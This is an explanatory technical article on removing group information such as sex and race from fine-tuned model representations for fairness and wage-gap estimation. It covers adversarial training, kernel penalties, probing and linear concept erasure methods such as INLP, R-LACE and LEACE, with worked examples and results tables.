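# Removing group membership from fine-tuned representations, and what it does for fairness claims and estimates of group gaps

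## How group membership comes to be encoded in a fine-tuned model

A foundation model is a machine learning model that developers train on a very large general dataset and then adapt to narrower tasks, such as sorting job applications or predicting wages. When the task concerns people, the numbers the adapted model computes on the way to a prediction usually contain information about their sex, race or other group membership, even if nobody supplied it. *Group removal* is any training or editing that aims to make group membership harder to predict from those numbers. Researchers have worked on it since 2013, mostly to make predictions fairer, but they disagree about how much it improves fairness. When economists use such models to measure a pay gap between groups, removal can also distort the estimate.

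### From a career history to a vector

*CAREER* (Vafa, Palikot and colleagues, 2022) presents a model of people's working lives. It turned 23.7 million American résumés into sequences of yearly job codes from a list of 330 occupations. It also included the year, the person's state of residence and their latest degree. The résumé data had no fields for sex, race or wages.

In the first phase, *pretraining*, the model takes the jobs a person has held up to some year and estimates whether the person will change jobs and, if so, to which one. Training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability it assigns to the job the person actually took. The model assigns each occupation, degree, state and year a vector, which is a list of numbers, and its first layer adds up the vectors that apply to the most recent job. Each later layer mixes in information from earlier jobs, giving more weight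 to those that a learned measure of similarity matches to the most recent one. The last layer outputs a vector called the *representation*. The model computes this representation, Z = g(X), from the career history X and then makes a prediction h(Z), so the prediction depends on the history only through Z.

The surveys economists use are far smaller than the pretraining dataset; the three in this study covered between 9,000 and 12,000 people each. *Fine-tuning* means continuing to train the pretrained model on a small dataset, such as one of these surveys. Developers can change what the model predicts during fine-tuning. Vafa, Athey and Blei (2024), in *Estimating Wage Disparities Using Foundation Models*, added a wage predictor on top of CAREER's representation and updated the whole model to predict wages in the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running survey of American families.

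Neither phase limits the representation to the information needed to predict that phase's target. In the original CAREER experiments, a representation tuned only to predict jobs also improved wage predictions in all six survey years tested. It had encoded information about wages along with information about jobs, and a representation can encode information about sex in the same way.

### Where the group information comes from

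The most obvious source of group information is a direct cue in the input. CAREER's job codes contain no names, but many hiring models take the raw text of a résumé, including the first name and pronouns. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Batista and Chintalapudi, 2026) gave language models pairs of résumés with identical work histories, education and skills. A male name, honorific and pronouns raised the estimates of three of the four models in the role of an ordinary recruiter, but of only one in the role of a senior expert.

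Deleting the direct cues leaves many features that correlate with the group. *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) removed first names, pronouns and titles from online biographies and sampled equal numbers of men and women in each of 21 occupations, so that occupation could not predict gender. A classifier using only which words occurred still identified the subject's gender correctly 65.5% of the time, and a neural network 68.2%, compared with 50% by chance. However, the deletion list was short and left in words such as "husband" and "mother", which were among the most predictive.

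In *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, Parasurama and Sedoc (2021) used 709,000 résumés from applicants to American IT firms. They matched men with women of similar experience, degree, field and skills, then deleted names, gendered words and hobbies. They measured how well classifiers identified gender using AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. A simple word-based classifier, whose clues included "ballet", "Wellesley", "forklift" and "sergeant", reached 0.75, and a larger neural model reached 0.82. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18 language models recovered gender even better, with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) between 0.91 and 0.98. But those résumés were synthetic and had stereotyped hobbies and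 activities added to them, so the scores are an upper limit and a poor guide to results for ordinary applicants.

A worker's job history alone can reveal much about their gender. Vafa, Athey and Blei used a pseudo R² to measure how well different summaries of a career predict gender. The measure is 0 for a model that does no better than guessing from the overall share of women and 1 for a perfect model. A regression on standard variables, including broad occupation and total years of experience, scored 0.14, while CAREER scored 0.51 with the full job history. A version with the current job but no earlier history scored 0.31. Adding whether the person worked in each earlier year did not raise that score, although career breaks are the textbook example of a revealing feature. Perhaps the breaks added so little because both versions also received total years of experience. The researchers fine-tuned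 these models to predict gender, so the scores measure how much information about gender a career history contains. A representation fine-tuned to predict wages may keep less of it.

A third source remains even if the representation holds nothing except what the task requires. Suppose that 50 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women in a dataset have the outcome Y = 1, say being qualified for a job, and that Z records Y perfectly and nothing else. Anyone who guesses "man" whenever Y = 1 and "woman" whenever Y = 0 will be right about 50 men and 80 women, or 65% of everyone. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, write the general case as a mixture:

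p(z | a) = π_a · p(z | Y = 1, a) + (1 − π_a) · p(z | Y = 0, a)

Here π_a is the share of group a with a positive outcome. If this share differs between men and women, their overall distributions of Z differ too, even if qualified men and qualified women have identical distributions of Z, and so do unqualified men and unqualified women. A good predictor of Y therefore contains some information about A.

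The recorded rates may not be the true ones. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a difference in prevalence, where the condition is more common in one group, from a difference in annotation, where labellers treated the groups differently. Amazon's résumé screening tool, which drew criticism in 2018 for a reported bias against women, learned from past hiring decisions that favoured men. Differences in prevalence and annotation look the same in a column of outcomes, so telling them apart requires knowing how the labels were produced.

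### What a probe measures

To find out whether a representation encodes the group, researchers freeze the model, collect Z for people whose group they know, and train a separate classifier, called a *probe*, to predict A from Z. *Decodability* is how well the best available probe predicts A for people it was not trained on. Parikh and colleagues, for example, trained five kinds of probe on each representation and reported the highest score. In their chest X-ray models, trained only to detect fluid in the lungs or an enlarged heart, the best probe predicted the patient's sex with an AUROC of 0.98.

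A low score can mean that the information is absent or that the probe is too simple to extract it, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out. High scores need a comparison, because a flexible probe can learn a good deal by itself. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes the usual control, which is to train the same probe on randomised labels and measure how much of its accuracy remains. Decodability also depends on the people in the test set. In the example of the 200 applicants, it would fall to chance if equal shares of men and women were qualified, even with no change to the model.

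A probe can score highly on group membership even when the model's prediction does not use it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this with grammatical tense. They trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences so that tense could not help with the task. Probes on those models still told past from present about 80% of the time, roughly as well as probes on models trained on mixed tenses. Much of the information came from pretraining. When random word vectors replaced the pretrained ones, probe accuracy on one model fell from 82% to 61%. A fine-tuned model can likewise encode sex or race without using it for its task.

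To show that a model uses a group cue, one has to change the cue and check whether the output changes. De-Arteaga and colleagues swapped the gendered words in biographies from which they had not been removed, and between 4.6% and 12.2% of the predicted occupations changed, depending on the type of model. Showing that a model uses the cue does not settle whether the result is unfair, because the neural network also gave weight to the word "women" in occupations that it identified equally well for men and women.

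Group information that a model's predictions barely use can still affect them after retraining. In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) fine-tuned a language model to predict occupations from biographies. They measured bias as the correlation between the model's advantage for women in an occupation and the share of women in it. Training on equal numbers of men and women per occupation cut this correlation from 0.76 to 0.32, but gender remained almost as easy to extract from the representation. Retraining only the final layer raised the correlation to 0.70. Deleting names and gendered words instead made gender much harder to extract but lowered the correlation only from 0.76 to 0.70. The ease of extracting gender is therefore a poor measure of bias in the predictions, though it does indicate what bias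 could return when someone reuses the representation.

### Fairness criteria and invariance

Judging the predictions themselves requires a criterion, and the common criteria conflict. Suppose a screening model selects some of the 200 applicants from the earlier example (the counts are invented).

| | Men | Women |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qualified, selected | 40 | 16 |
| Qualified, rejected | 10 | 4 |
| Unqualified, selected | 10 | 16 |
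| Unqualified, rejected | 40 | 64 |
| **Total** | **100** | **100** |

*Demographic parity* requires that each group receive positive predictions at the same rate. The model selects 50 of 100 men and 32 of 100 women, so it fails. *Equalized odds* requires the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate in each group. The model selects 80% of the qualified men (40 of 50), 80% of the qualified women (16 of 20), and 20% of the unqualified people in each group, so it passes. *Calibration by group* requires that a given score correspond to the same observed outcome rate in each group. This model has only two scores, "select" and "reject". Among the people it selects, 80% of the men and 50% of the women are qualified, so it fails. An employer would find half of the selected women unqualified, even though an unqualified woman was no more likely to be selected than an unqualified man.

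Group removal works on Z, one step before the prediction, and has targets of its own. *Marginal invariance* means that the representation has the same distribution in every group:

Z ⊥ A, or p(z | a) = p(z) for every group a

The sign ⊥ stands for statistical independence. Under this condition no probe, however powerful, can beat a constant guess. *Class-conditional invariance* asks for the same distribution only among people with the same outcome:

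Z ⊥ A | Y, or p(z | y, a) = p(z | y) for every group a and outcome y

The representation Z that records only the label Y satisfies class-conditional invariance, since qualified men and qualified women get the same Z. It does not satisfy marginal invariance, because a probe could still guess the group correctly 65% of the time. If the prediction depends only on Z, marginal invariance leads to demographic parity and class-conditional invariance leads to equalized odds.

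The marginal version came first. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) credits Richard Zemel and colleagues with introducing fair representation learning in 2013. They wanted an encoding that would "lose any information that can identify" a person as a member of the protected group and keep as much of the rest as possible, so that other parties could in principle use the cleaned data without producing unequal outcomes. Their method, as *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (2021) describes it, gave each person a probability of belonging to each of k prototypes, or clusters, and minimised a weighted sum of three losses:

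L = λ_x L_x + λ_z L_z + λ_y L_y

L_x increases as the encoding becomes less like the original data, L_z as it moves further from meeting the chosen definition of fairness, and L_y as predictions made from it get worse. Jones and colleagues note that the aim at the time was demographic parity, and that later work applied the method in settings such as medical diagnosis, where accuracy for every group matters more than equal rates of positive predictions.

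### Two meanings of "debiasing"

Papers on fairness often call this kind of removal "debiasing", while economists and statisticians use the word to mean correcting an error in an estimate. Women in the United States earn roughly 80% of men's hourly wage, and Vafa, Athey and Blei wanted to know how much of that difference remains between women and men with the same career history. Economists call the remainder the unexplained gap.

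A representation that hides gender can distort estimates of the gender wage gap. In the data, one of the career patterns that mattered most for wages was having worked as a computer scientist or engineering technician before becoming a manager. Managers with this background were 83% male and earned more than other managers. If the representation blurs this background to hide gender, the analysis compares female managers with men whose careers were different, and it counts pay differences due to those careers as unexplained. This is *omitted variable bias*, the error that arises when an analysis leaves out information related to both group and outcome.

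*Debiased fine-tuning*, as the term is used here, trains the representation to reduce error in the estimated gender wage gap. One version trains it to predict gender as well as wages. The estimate requires only the information in a career history that is related to both gender and pay, but a method that removes everything that predicts gender will remove that information too.

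## Training penalties that discourage encoding group membership

Ordinary fine-tuning does nothing to remove information about the group A from the representation Z. Developers can change this by adding a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

min over g and h: L_Y(h(Z), Y) + λ · D(Z, A), where Z = g(X)

Here the *encoder* g computes the representation and the *task head* h makes the prediction. L_Y is the task loss, which increases as the predictions get worse. D measures the statistical dependence between representation and group, and is zero when they are independent. The developer chooses the weight λ.

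With λ = 0 there is no penalty, and this is ordinary fine-tuning. At moderate values, training removes a piece of group information whenever doing so lowers the weighted penalty by more than it raises the task loss. A résumé model would drop first names at a lower λ than career features that predict both sex and qualifications, because first names hardly help predict who is qualified.

When λ is very large, the penalty dominates training, and the easiest way to bring it to zero is to give everyone the same representation. Better solutions usually exist, but training may not find them. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained a model to predict the sentiment of tweets while hiding the author's race. Accuracy was 67.4% with no penalty and 50%, which is chance level, at λ = 5. If Y and A are correlated and the penalty requires Z to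 be fully independent of A, even a perfect solution loses some accuracy, because Z cannot record Y exactly.

### Adversarial training with gradient reversal

Dependence between a vector of several hundred numbers and a group label is hard to measure directly. Adversarial training estimates it with a second classifier, the *adversary* c, which learns to predict A from Z while fine-tuning is under way. The three parts of the model have different objectives:

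- adversary: minimise L_A(c(Z), A)
- task head: minimise L_Y(h(Z), Y)
- encoder: minimise L_Y(h(Z), Y) − λ · L_A(c(Z), A)

The minus sign means that the encoder's updates make the adversary's predictions worse. Yaroslav Ganin and Victor Lempitsky introduced a convenient way to train all three parts at once in 2015, the *gradient reversal layer*, which sits between the encoder and the adversary. One update goes as follows:

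1. The encoder computes Z for a batch, a small sample of the training data.
2. The task head predicts Y from Z. The reversal layer passes Z on unchanged to the adversary, which predicts A.
3. The task head's parameters move in the direction that lowers L_Y, and the adversary's in the direction that lowers L_A.
4. The gradient of L_A, which shows how each change in Z would affect the adversary's loss, travels back towards the encoder. The reversal layer multiplies it by −λ on the way.
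5. The encoder's parameters θ move by a step of size η that lowers L_Y and raises L_A: θ ← θ − η(∂L_Y/∂θ − λ · ∂L_A/∂θ).

If this works, the adversary ends up guessing. But an adversary that guesses is weak evidence that the information has gone. The amount of group information in Z is the *mutual information* I(Z; A) = H(A) − H(A | Z), where H(A) is the uncertainty about the group beforehand and H(A | Z) is what remains for someone who knows Z. If L_A is the cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for classifiers, then its average can never fall below H(A | Z), and only the best possible classifier reaches that value. So

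H(A) − L_A ≤ I(Z; A)

The encoder's updates reduce the group information that the adversary detects, which is only a lower bound on the information in the representation. The adversary can miss some of it because it has too few parameters to represent the pattern that reveals the group, or because it is still fitted to the representation from a few updates ago. In the second case, the encoder can rearrange the information faster than the adversary relearns it, and a classifier trained from scratch on the final representation may then recover it.

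Elazar and Goldberg measured this gap on Twitter data with equal numbers in each group and outcome. After training, they froze the encoder and trained a new probe with the same architecture as the adversary. The adversary's accuracy was around 50% in every case.

| Task | Group | Probe accuracy, no penalty | Probe accuracy, adversarial training | Change in task accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
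| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% | −2.7 |
| Whether a tweet mentions a user | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% | +0.3 |
| Whether a tweet mentions a user | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | −1.9 |
| Whether a tweet mentions a user | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% | −2.2 |

For gender and age, adversarial training lowered task accuracy by about as many points as it lowered probe accuracy. On tweets not used in the adversarial training, the probe for race in the sentiment model was even more accurate, at 59.7%. Some of the remaining information about group membership was in rare words. Tweets for which the probes consistently identified the author's race correctly had rarer words than tweets on which the probes disagreed, perhaps because rare words receive few updates during training.

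Making the adversary stronger helped only in some cases. Tripling λ raised the probe's accuracy on race from 56.0% to 60.2%. Using five adversaries with different starting parameters lowered it to 54.8%, but with ten, the model failed to learn the sentiment task.

### Penalties that need no adversary

Other penalties replace the adversary with a fixed formula, so there is no second network to fall behind. *Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) compares the groups' average representations after a transformation φ:

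MMD² = ‖ E[φ(Z) | A = 0] − E[φ(Z) | A = 1] ‖²

If φ leaves Z unchanged, this is the squared distance between the two group means. Groups with equal means can still differ in spread, which a probe could exploit, so developers usually choose a φ that also captures such differences. They never have to compute φ itself. A *kernel* k(z, z′), which measures how similar two representations are, is enough:

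MMD² = E[k(z₀, z₀′)] + E[k(z₁, z₁′)] − 2E[k(z₀, z₁)]

Here z₀ and z₀′ are the representations of two random members of group 0, and z₁ and z₁′ those of two random members of group 1. The penalty is large when representations are more similar within groups than between them. With the Gaussian kernel, k(z, z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2σ²), MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical, which is marginal invariance. The developer has to choose the width σ. If σ is much larger than the usual distance between representations, the penalty mostly measures the difference between the group means. If σ is much smaller, nearly every pair counts as dissimilar and the penalty provides little training signal.

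The *Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion* (HSIC) also handles attributes with many values, such as age. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, use it to edit representations after training, and give the estimate for a batch of n people:

HSIC = (1/n²) · trace(KHLH), with H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ

K is an n × n table of the similarity between each pair of representations, L is the same table for the group labels, and H subtracts the averages. HSIC is large when people with similar representations tend to have similar labels. For two groups coded 0 and 1, with a share p in group 1 and a linear kernel on the labels, HSIC equals p²(1 − p)² times MMD². The two penalties then differ only in scale, which matters for choosing λ. For the same MMD², HSIC is about 28 times smaller when one group makes up 5% of the data than when it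 makes up half.

A third option is to limit the mutual information itself. The adversary's loss gives only a lower bound, and lowering an upper bound is safer. Mutual information is the average distance between each group's distribution of Z and the overall distribution, measured by the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*. Replacing the overall distribution p(z) with any convenient distribution r(z) can only increase that average:

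E_a[KL(p(z | a) ‖ r(z))] = I(Z; A) + KL(p(z) ‖ r(z)) ≥ I(Z; A)

Reducing the left-hand side caps the group information, but it also penalises any mismatch between p(z) and r(z), including mismatches unrelated to the group. It also requires a formula for p(z | a), which an ordinary encoder does not supply.

### Class-conditional versions

All these penalties encourage marginal invariance, so they penalise a representation for recording the outcome whenever outcomes differ between groups. In the example of 200 applicants, 50% of the men and 20% of the women are qualified. If Z records only whether someone is qualified, the squared gap between the group means is (0.5 − 0.2)² = 0.09, HSIC with linear kernels is 0.0056, and the mutual information is 0.07 bits. All three are zero when computed separately for qualified and unqualified applicants.

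A class-conditional penalty therefore measures dependence separately among people with the same outcome and adds up the results:

D_cond(Z, A) = Σ_y D(Z, A | Y = y)

For MMD and HSIC, conditioning on the outcome Y means splitting each batch by Y before applying the formula. For mutual information, it means penalizing I(Z; A | Y). For adversarial training, *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston and colleagues, 2019) uses a separate adversary for each of the two outcomes, so that neither can lower its loss by inferring Y and predicting the group from it. The paper also replaces the usual losses with the *balanced error rate*, the sum of the false positive and false negative rates. If 5% of people belong to a minority, an adversary that always predicts "majority" has an ordinary error rate of only 5%, but its balanced error rate is 1, the same as a coin toss.

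### Penalising only what fine-tuning changes

When a developer updates all the weights of a foundation model, the penalty can change anything the encoder learned in pretraining. Many developers instead freeze the pretrained weights and train an *adapter*, a small set of added parameters, because this needs far less memory. The penalty can then change group information only through the adapter.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FairReL*, turned this restriction into a design. They built a detector of faked videos on CLIP, a pretrained image model, and wanted it to make similar errors for six groups defined by sex and race. They split the weight matrices in CLIP's attention layers into components ordered by size, froze the 1,023 largest and trained only the smallest. During training they also ran each image through the model with the frozen part set to zero, which yields a representation z_Δ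 of what fine-tuning had changed. Their penalty aligns the group means of z_Δ among images with the same label, real or fake:

L = Σ_y Σ_a ‖ μ_{y,a} − μ̄_y ‖²

μ_{y,a} is the mean of z_Δ for group a among images with label y, and μ̄_y is the average of these means across groups. This penalty is a class-conditional MMD with φ(Z) = Z, extended to six groups. Another penalty reduces differences between groups in image features at several spatial scales. Training used one collection of videos, and testing used others. The table shows results for the largest test set that included all six groups. Disparity is the sum over groups of the absolute difference between each group's false positive rate and the overall rate, in percentage points.

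| Penalty | AUROC (%) | Disparity |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 65.1 | 52.0 |
| Gradient reversal | 64.2 | 49.7 |
| Mean alignment, full representation | 66.0 | 49.2 |
| Mean alignment, z_Δ only | 65.2 | 45.6 |
| FairReL (z_Δ alignment plus spatial penalty) | 66.3 | 38.4 |
| FairReL without conditioning on the label | 62.5 | 40.1 |

About half of FairReL's improvement over no penalty appears only when the spatial penalty is added to the alignment of means, so the comparison with gradient reversal overstates what alignment achieves alone. In the last row, which tests class-conditioning directly, aligning the groups regardless of label lowered AUROC by almost four points and made the disparity slightly worse. A disparity of 38 points is still large, and the detector is not very accurate on this test set.

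Lu and colleagues target the shift that arises when the fine-tuning data contain few people from some groups. They leave the frozen part unchanged and expect it to encode skin tone, face shape and other cues to gender, so the method does not make the representation as a whole independent of the group.

The penalty is also hard to estimate when some groups are small. Black women account for 1,111 of the 75,629 images in the collection Lu and colleagues trained on, so a random batch of 64 would contain fewer than one on average, and the penalty needs both real and fake images of them. Sampling noise also makes groups look different when they are not. With m people from each of two groups, the squared distance between the sample means averages 2/m times the variance of Z even if the groups' distributions are identical, which is 40% of the variance when m = 5. Lu and colleagues drew 10 to 12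 images per group in each batch. When fewer than two images had a given combination of group and label, they substituted a running average from earlier batches.

### Working without group labels

FairReL needs sex and race labels for everyone in the training images, but not for the people it is later used on. Organisations often lack such labels. In *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026) avoid collecting them for training by applying the penalty during pretraining on synthetic data. A user gives their model, FairTFM, table rows with known outcomes, and it predicts the outcomes of new rows without any change to its weights. For each of 300,000 synthetic training tables, the researchers picked a column at random, divided its values into groups if they were continuous, and used gradient reversal to discourage the model from encoding those groups.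 A bank that wants predictions to ignore gender marks it as the sensitive column in the rows it supplies, so it still needs gender labels for those rows.

They tested FairTFM on 120 tasks from American census surveys, with gender, age or race as the sensitive column. The gaps below are in percentage points. The equalized odds gap is the difference between groups in true positive rate or false positive rate, whichever is larger.

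| Model | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| TabPFNv2.5 (no penalty) | 77.0% | 12.1 | 14.5 |
| FairTFM, λ = 0.7 | 72.9% | 7.7 | 9.8 |
| FairTFM, λ = 10 | 71.1% | 6.3 | 7.6 |
| FairTFM, λ = 25 | 68.8% | 5.9 | 7.2 |

Most of the gain in fairness comes at the lowest penalty weight. Raising λ from 0.7 to 25 lowered accuracy by another four points and narrowed the demographic parity gap by less than two. The comparison with TabPFNv2.5, in the first row, exaggerates how much accuracy the penalty takes away, because TabPFNv2.5 is a stronger model to begin with. On ten of the tasks, Kenfack and colleagues compared FairTFM at λ = 0.7 with a model of the same basic design and training but no penalty, and the two reached very similar accuracy.

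Probes support the claim that the penalty removes group information. On income data from Alabama, they predicted the sensitive attribute with an average AUROC of 0.75 from the unpenalised model's representation and 0.54 from FairTFM's at λ = 25. However, the training objective does not match Kenfack and colleagues' definition of a fair representation, which requires class-conditional invariance. Their adversary does not take the outcome into account, so training pushes the representation towards marginal invariance instead.

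When a language model writes text, there may be no individuals to label. Lan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Acmite*, penalise the dependence of the model's output on stereotypes. They collected 3,953 statements of gender stereotypes and compared the model's probabilities for each next word with and without a relevant stereotype in the prompt. The penalty is the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities. It has the same form as the upper bound on mutual information, with the output in place of Z and the stereotype in place of A, and can be computed from the model's output probabilities. A second term pulls the output towards what the model writes when the prompt contains a fair counterpart of the stereotype. Training changes only a low-rank adapter, which adds a small correction to the frozen weights.

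CrowS-Pairs measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to its counterpart, with 50% as the ideal. Acmite lowered the score from 59.1% to 55.6% on Phi-4-mini, from 57.5% to 56.3% on Qwen3 and from 63.4% to 59.4% on Llama 3.1. The mutual information term was not responsible for this, since Phi-4-mini scored 55.0% without it. The term did matter for questions whose text does not settle the answer, where the full method reduced measured bias by 71%, compared with 4% without the term.

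Acmite's adapter switches on only when a prompt resembles one of the collected stereotypes. Otherwise the original model runs unchanged, so Acmite alters what the model writes about gender in certain contexts but leaves the information in the base model's weights. The adapter switched on for about 1% of the questions in a mathematics test. With the adapter always on, Phi-4-mini scored 77.7% on that test instead of 81.2%.

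### Whether mitigation survives later fine-tuning

One organisation may fine-tune a model with a penalty, and another may then fine-tune it further. Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, simulated this with the language model RoBERTa. They fine-tuned it on one dataset with a penalty, discarded the task head, and fine-tuned the encoder with a new head on other data without a penalty. For hate speech detection, the penalty limited how much a prediction changed when they deleted a group term such as "muslim". They also tried an adversary, but it produced unusable classifiers on this task. The table shows the sum, over 25 group terms, of the absolute difference between the false positive rate for sentences containing the term and the overall rate. A lower sum is better.

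| First dataset → final dataset | Final dataset only, no penalty | Both datasets, no penalty | Penalty in first stage | Final dataset only, with penalty |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gab → Gab (other half) | 21.5 | 17.7 | 10.0 | 4.8 |
| Gab → Stormfront | 11.5 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 3.8 |
| Stormfront → Gab | 20.0 | 14.0 | 12.2 | 4.2 |

The benefit clearly persisted when the second stage used more data of the same kind. When the data came from a different website, training on a second hate speech dataset produced most of the improvement over the first column, even without a penalty, and the further improvement from the penalty was within the spread of the results. Applying a penalty in the final stage did much better in every row. The two-stage procedure backfired in one case, a model that works out whom a pronoun refers to. After a first stage of predicting occupations with an adversarial penalty,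 its gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences was 9.3 points, compared with 8.0 for a model that had skipped that stage.

Freezing the encoder after the first stage did not reliably preserve the effect. It reduced bias in one of three tests and increased it in the other two. Jin and colleagues suggest that a model with a frozen encoder has less capacity to fit the new task, so it relies more on simple, misleading cues.

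In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, by contrast, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) found that reducing a pretrained model's stereotypes before fine-tuning did little to reduce discrimination by the finished classifier on two classification tasks. Biases in the fine-tuning data explained the disparities better, but simple changes to how often words appeared together in those data did not help either once the model had been pretrained. These results are compatible with those of Jin and colleagues, who penalised errors on a task close to the final one, because Steed and colleagues altered the model's general associations, which a classifier may never use. Kaneko, Bollegala and Baldwin, in *The Gaps between Fine Tuning and In-context Learning in Bias Evaluation*, likewise report a low correlation between bias scores for the pretrained model and for its fine-tuned versions.

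*Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) trained debiasing weights on base models and added them to versions of Llama and Mistral already fine-tuned to follow instructions. The weights still reduced bias in these models. The paper infers that models fine-tuned from an unbiased base will also be essentially unbiased. But the experiment added the weights after fine-tuning, so it did not test whether debiasing survives fine-tuning.

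Bias carries over when users adapt a model by prompting alone, which changes no weights. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) found a correlation of at least 0.94 between a model's gender bias before and after prompting on a pronoun task. Fine-tuning, by contrast, can introduce new bias. Gandhi, Singh and Hegde (2026) argue in *RobustDebias* that it often amplifies social biases, so they apply their mitigation during fine-tuning. The hate speech results also favour mitigating bias at that stage.

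## Removing group information by linear projection

A developer who has already fine-tuned a model can edit its representations instead of training it again with a penalty. The usual edit is a *linear projection*: a fixed matrix P that multiplies every representation Z and deletes the directions in which the groups differ. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, add one to a classifier as follows:

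1. Fine-tune the model to predict Y, with no penalty.
2. Freeze the encoder, compute Z for people whose group is on record, and use these data to calculate P.
3. Insert P between the encoder and the final layer, so that the model predicts from PZ.
4. Refit the final layer alone, because its old weights may rely on directions that P has deleted.

Only the second step needs group labels, since the finished model applies the same matrix to everyone. A developer can also insert a projection between two rounds of fine-tuning. But if the later round updates the encoder, the developer has to recalculate P, because the representations change and the old P may no longer remove the group information.

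### A two-dimensional example

Suppose a representation has only two coordinates, z₁ and z₂, and that two groups of equal size have the means (1, 0.5) and (−1, −0.5). The difference between the means is δ = (2, 1). Dividing δ by its length, √5, gives the unit vector u, and the projection subtracts from each representation its component along u:

P = I − uuᵀ, so Pz = (0.2z₁ − 0.4z₂, −0.4z₁ + 0.8z₂)

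Both group means move to (0, 0). This edit is called *mean projection*.

Now suppose the first axis represents the feature the task needs, such as how qualified an applicant is. The projection moves the point (1, 0) to (0.2, −0.4), whose squared length is 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.2. The task feature keeps only one fifth of its squared length because its axis points in nearly the same direction as the difference between the groups.

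### Iterative nullspace projection

Early work on word vectors chose the direction by hand, for example by subtracting the vector for "she" from the vector for "he". *Iterative nullspace projection* (INLP), the method in *Null It Out*, learns the directions from data in a loop:

1. Train a linear classifier with weights w to predict A from Z.
2. Replace Z with (I − wwᵀ/wᵀw)Z, which makes the classifier's score wᵀZ zero for everyone.
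3. Train a new classifier on the edited representations, and repeat until no classifier does better than always guessing the larger group.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on the vectors of words with strong male or female associations. A linear classifier distinguished the two groups with 100% accuracy before INLP and 49.3% accuracy after 35 rounds.

INLP needs so many rounds because a classifier's weights usually point in a different direction from the difference in means. In the two-dimensional example, suppose that within each group z₁ has a variance of 4, z₂ has a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated. A classifier fitted by least squares gives more weight to the less noisy coordinate, so its weights are proportional to (1, 2), while the difference in means is proportional to (2, 1). Removing the classifier's direction moves the group means to (0.6, −0.3) and (−0.6, 0.3), which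 still differ. A second round removes this difference but also the only remaining dimension, whereas mean projection equalises the means and keeps one dimension.

INLP can delete many more dimensions than necessary. In one experiment, researchers tried to remove information about 18 parts of speech from the representation in BERT, a language model. Twenty rounds of INLP deleted 360 dimensions, and a classifier could still predict the part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one. LEACE, a later method described below, deleted 17. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) compared one mean projection with 35 rounds of INLP on word vectors. The single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well and changed the words' nearest neighbours less. INLP scored better on WEAT, a test of stereotyped associations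 between words, but most of its effects appeared after linear classifiers had already failed. The researchers therefore doubted that the extra rounds were removing subtler forms of bias.

### R-LACE, a minimax version

INLP trains a classifier and then deletes whatever it used, without asking which deletion would do most damage to the *next* classifier. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, put that question into the objective:

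min over θ, max over P in 𝒫ₖ: Σᵢ ℓ(aᵢ, θᵀPzᵢ)

Here θ is the weight vector of a linear classifier, ℓ is its loss on person i, and 𝒫ₖ is the set of orthogonal projections that delete k directions. The method is adversarial training with a frozen encoder, so only the projection can change to raise the classifier's loss. The developer chooses k, ideally the smallest value that raises the loss to its maximum.

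With squared loss the problem has an exact solution, which is to delete the covariance between Z and A. For two groups that covariance points along δ, so the solution is mean projection. Logistic regression has no such formula, and gradient methods struggle because 𝒫ₖ is not convex: the average of two projections is usually not a projection. *Relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure* (R-LACE) therefore searches a larger, convex set, the symmetric matrices whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and have a fixed sum. It repeats three steps:

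1. Hold P fixed and adjust θ to lower the loss.
2. Hold θ fixed and adjust P to raise the loss.
3. Replace P with the nearest matrix in the allowed set.

### Why equal group means are enough

Linear erasure means that no linear classifier can predict the group from the representation better than a constant guess. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that this holds exactly when every group has the same mean representation, if performance is measured by a convex loss such as squared error or cross-entropy.

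Take a linear classifier with the score s(z) = b + wᵀz, and call the group means μ₀ and μ₁. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex loss over many scores is at least the loss at their average. The average score in group a is b + wᵀμₐ, so

E[L(s(Z), A)] ≥ Σₐ P(A = a) · L(b + wᵀμₐ, a)

If the means are equal, b + wᵀμₐ is the same for both groups, so the right-hand side is the loss of a classifier that gives everyone that score. Every linear classifier therefore has at least as high a loss as some constant guess.

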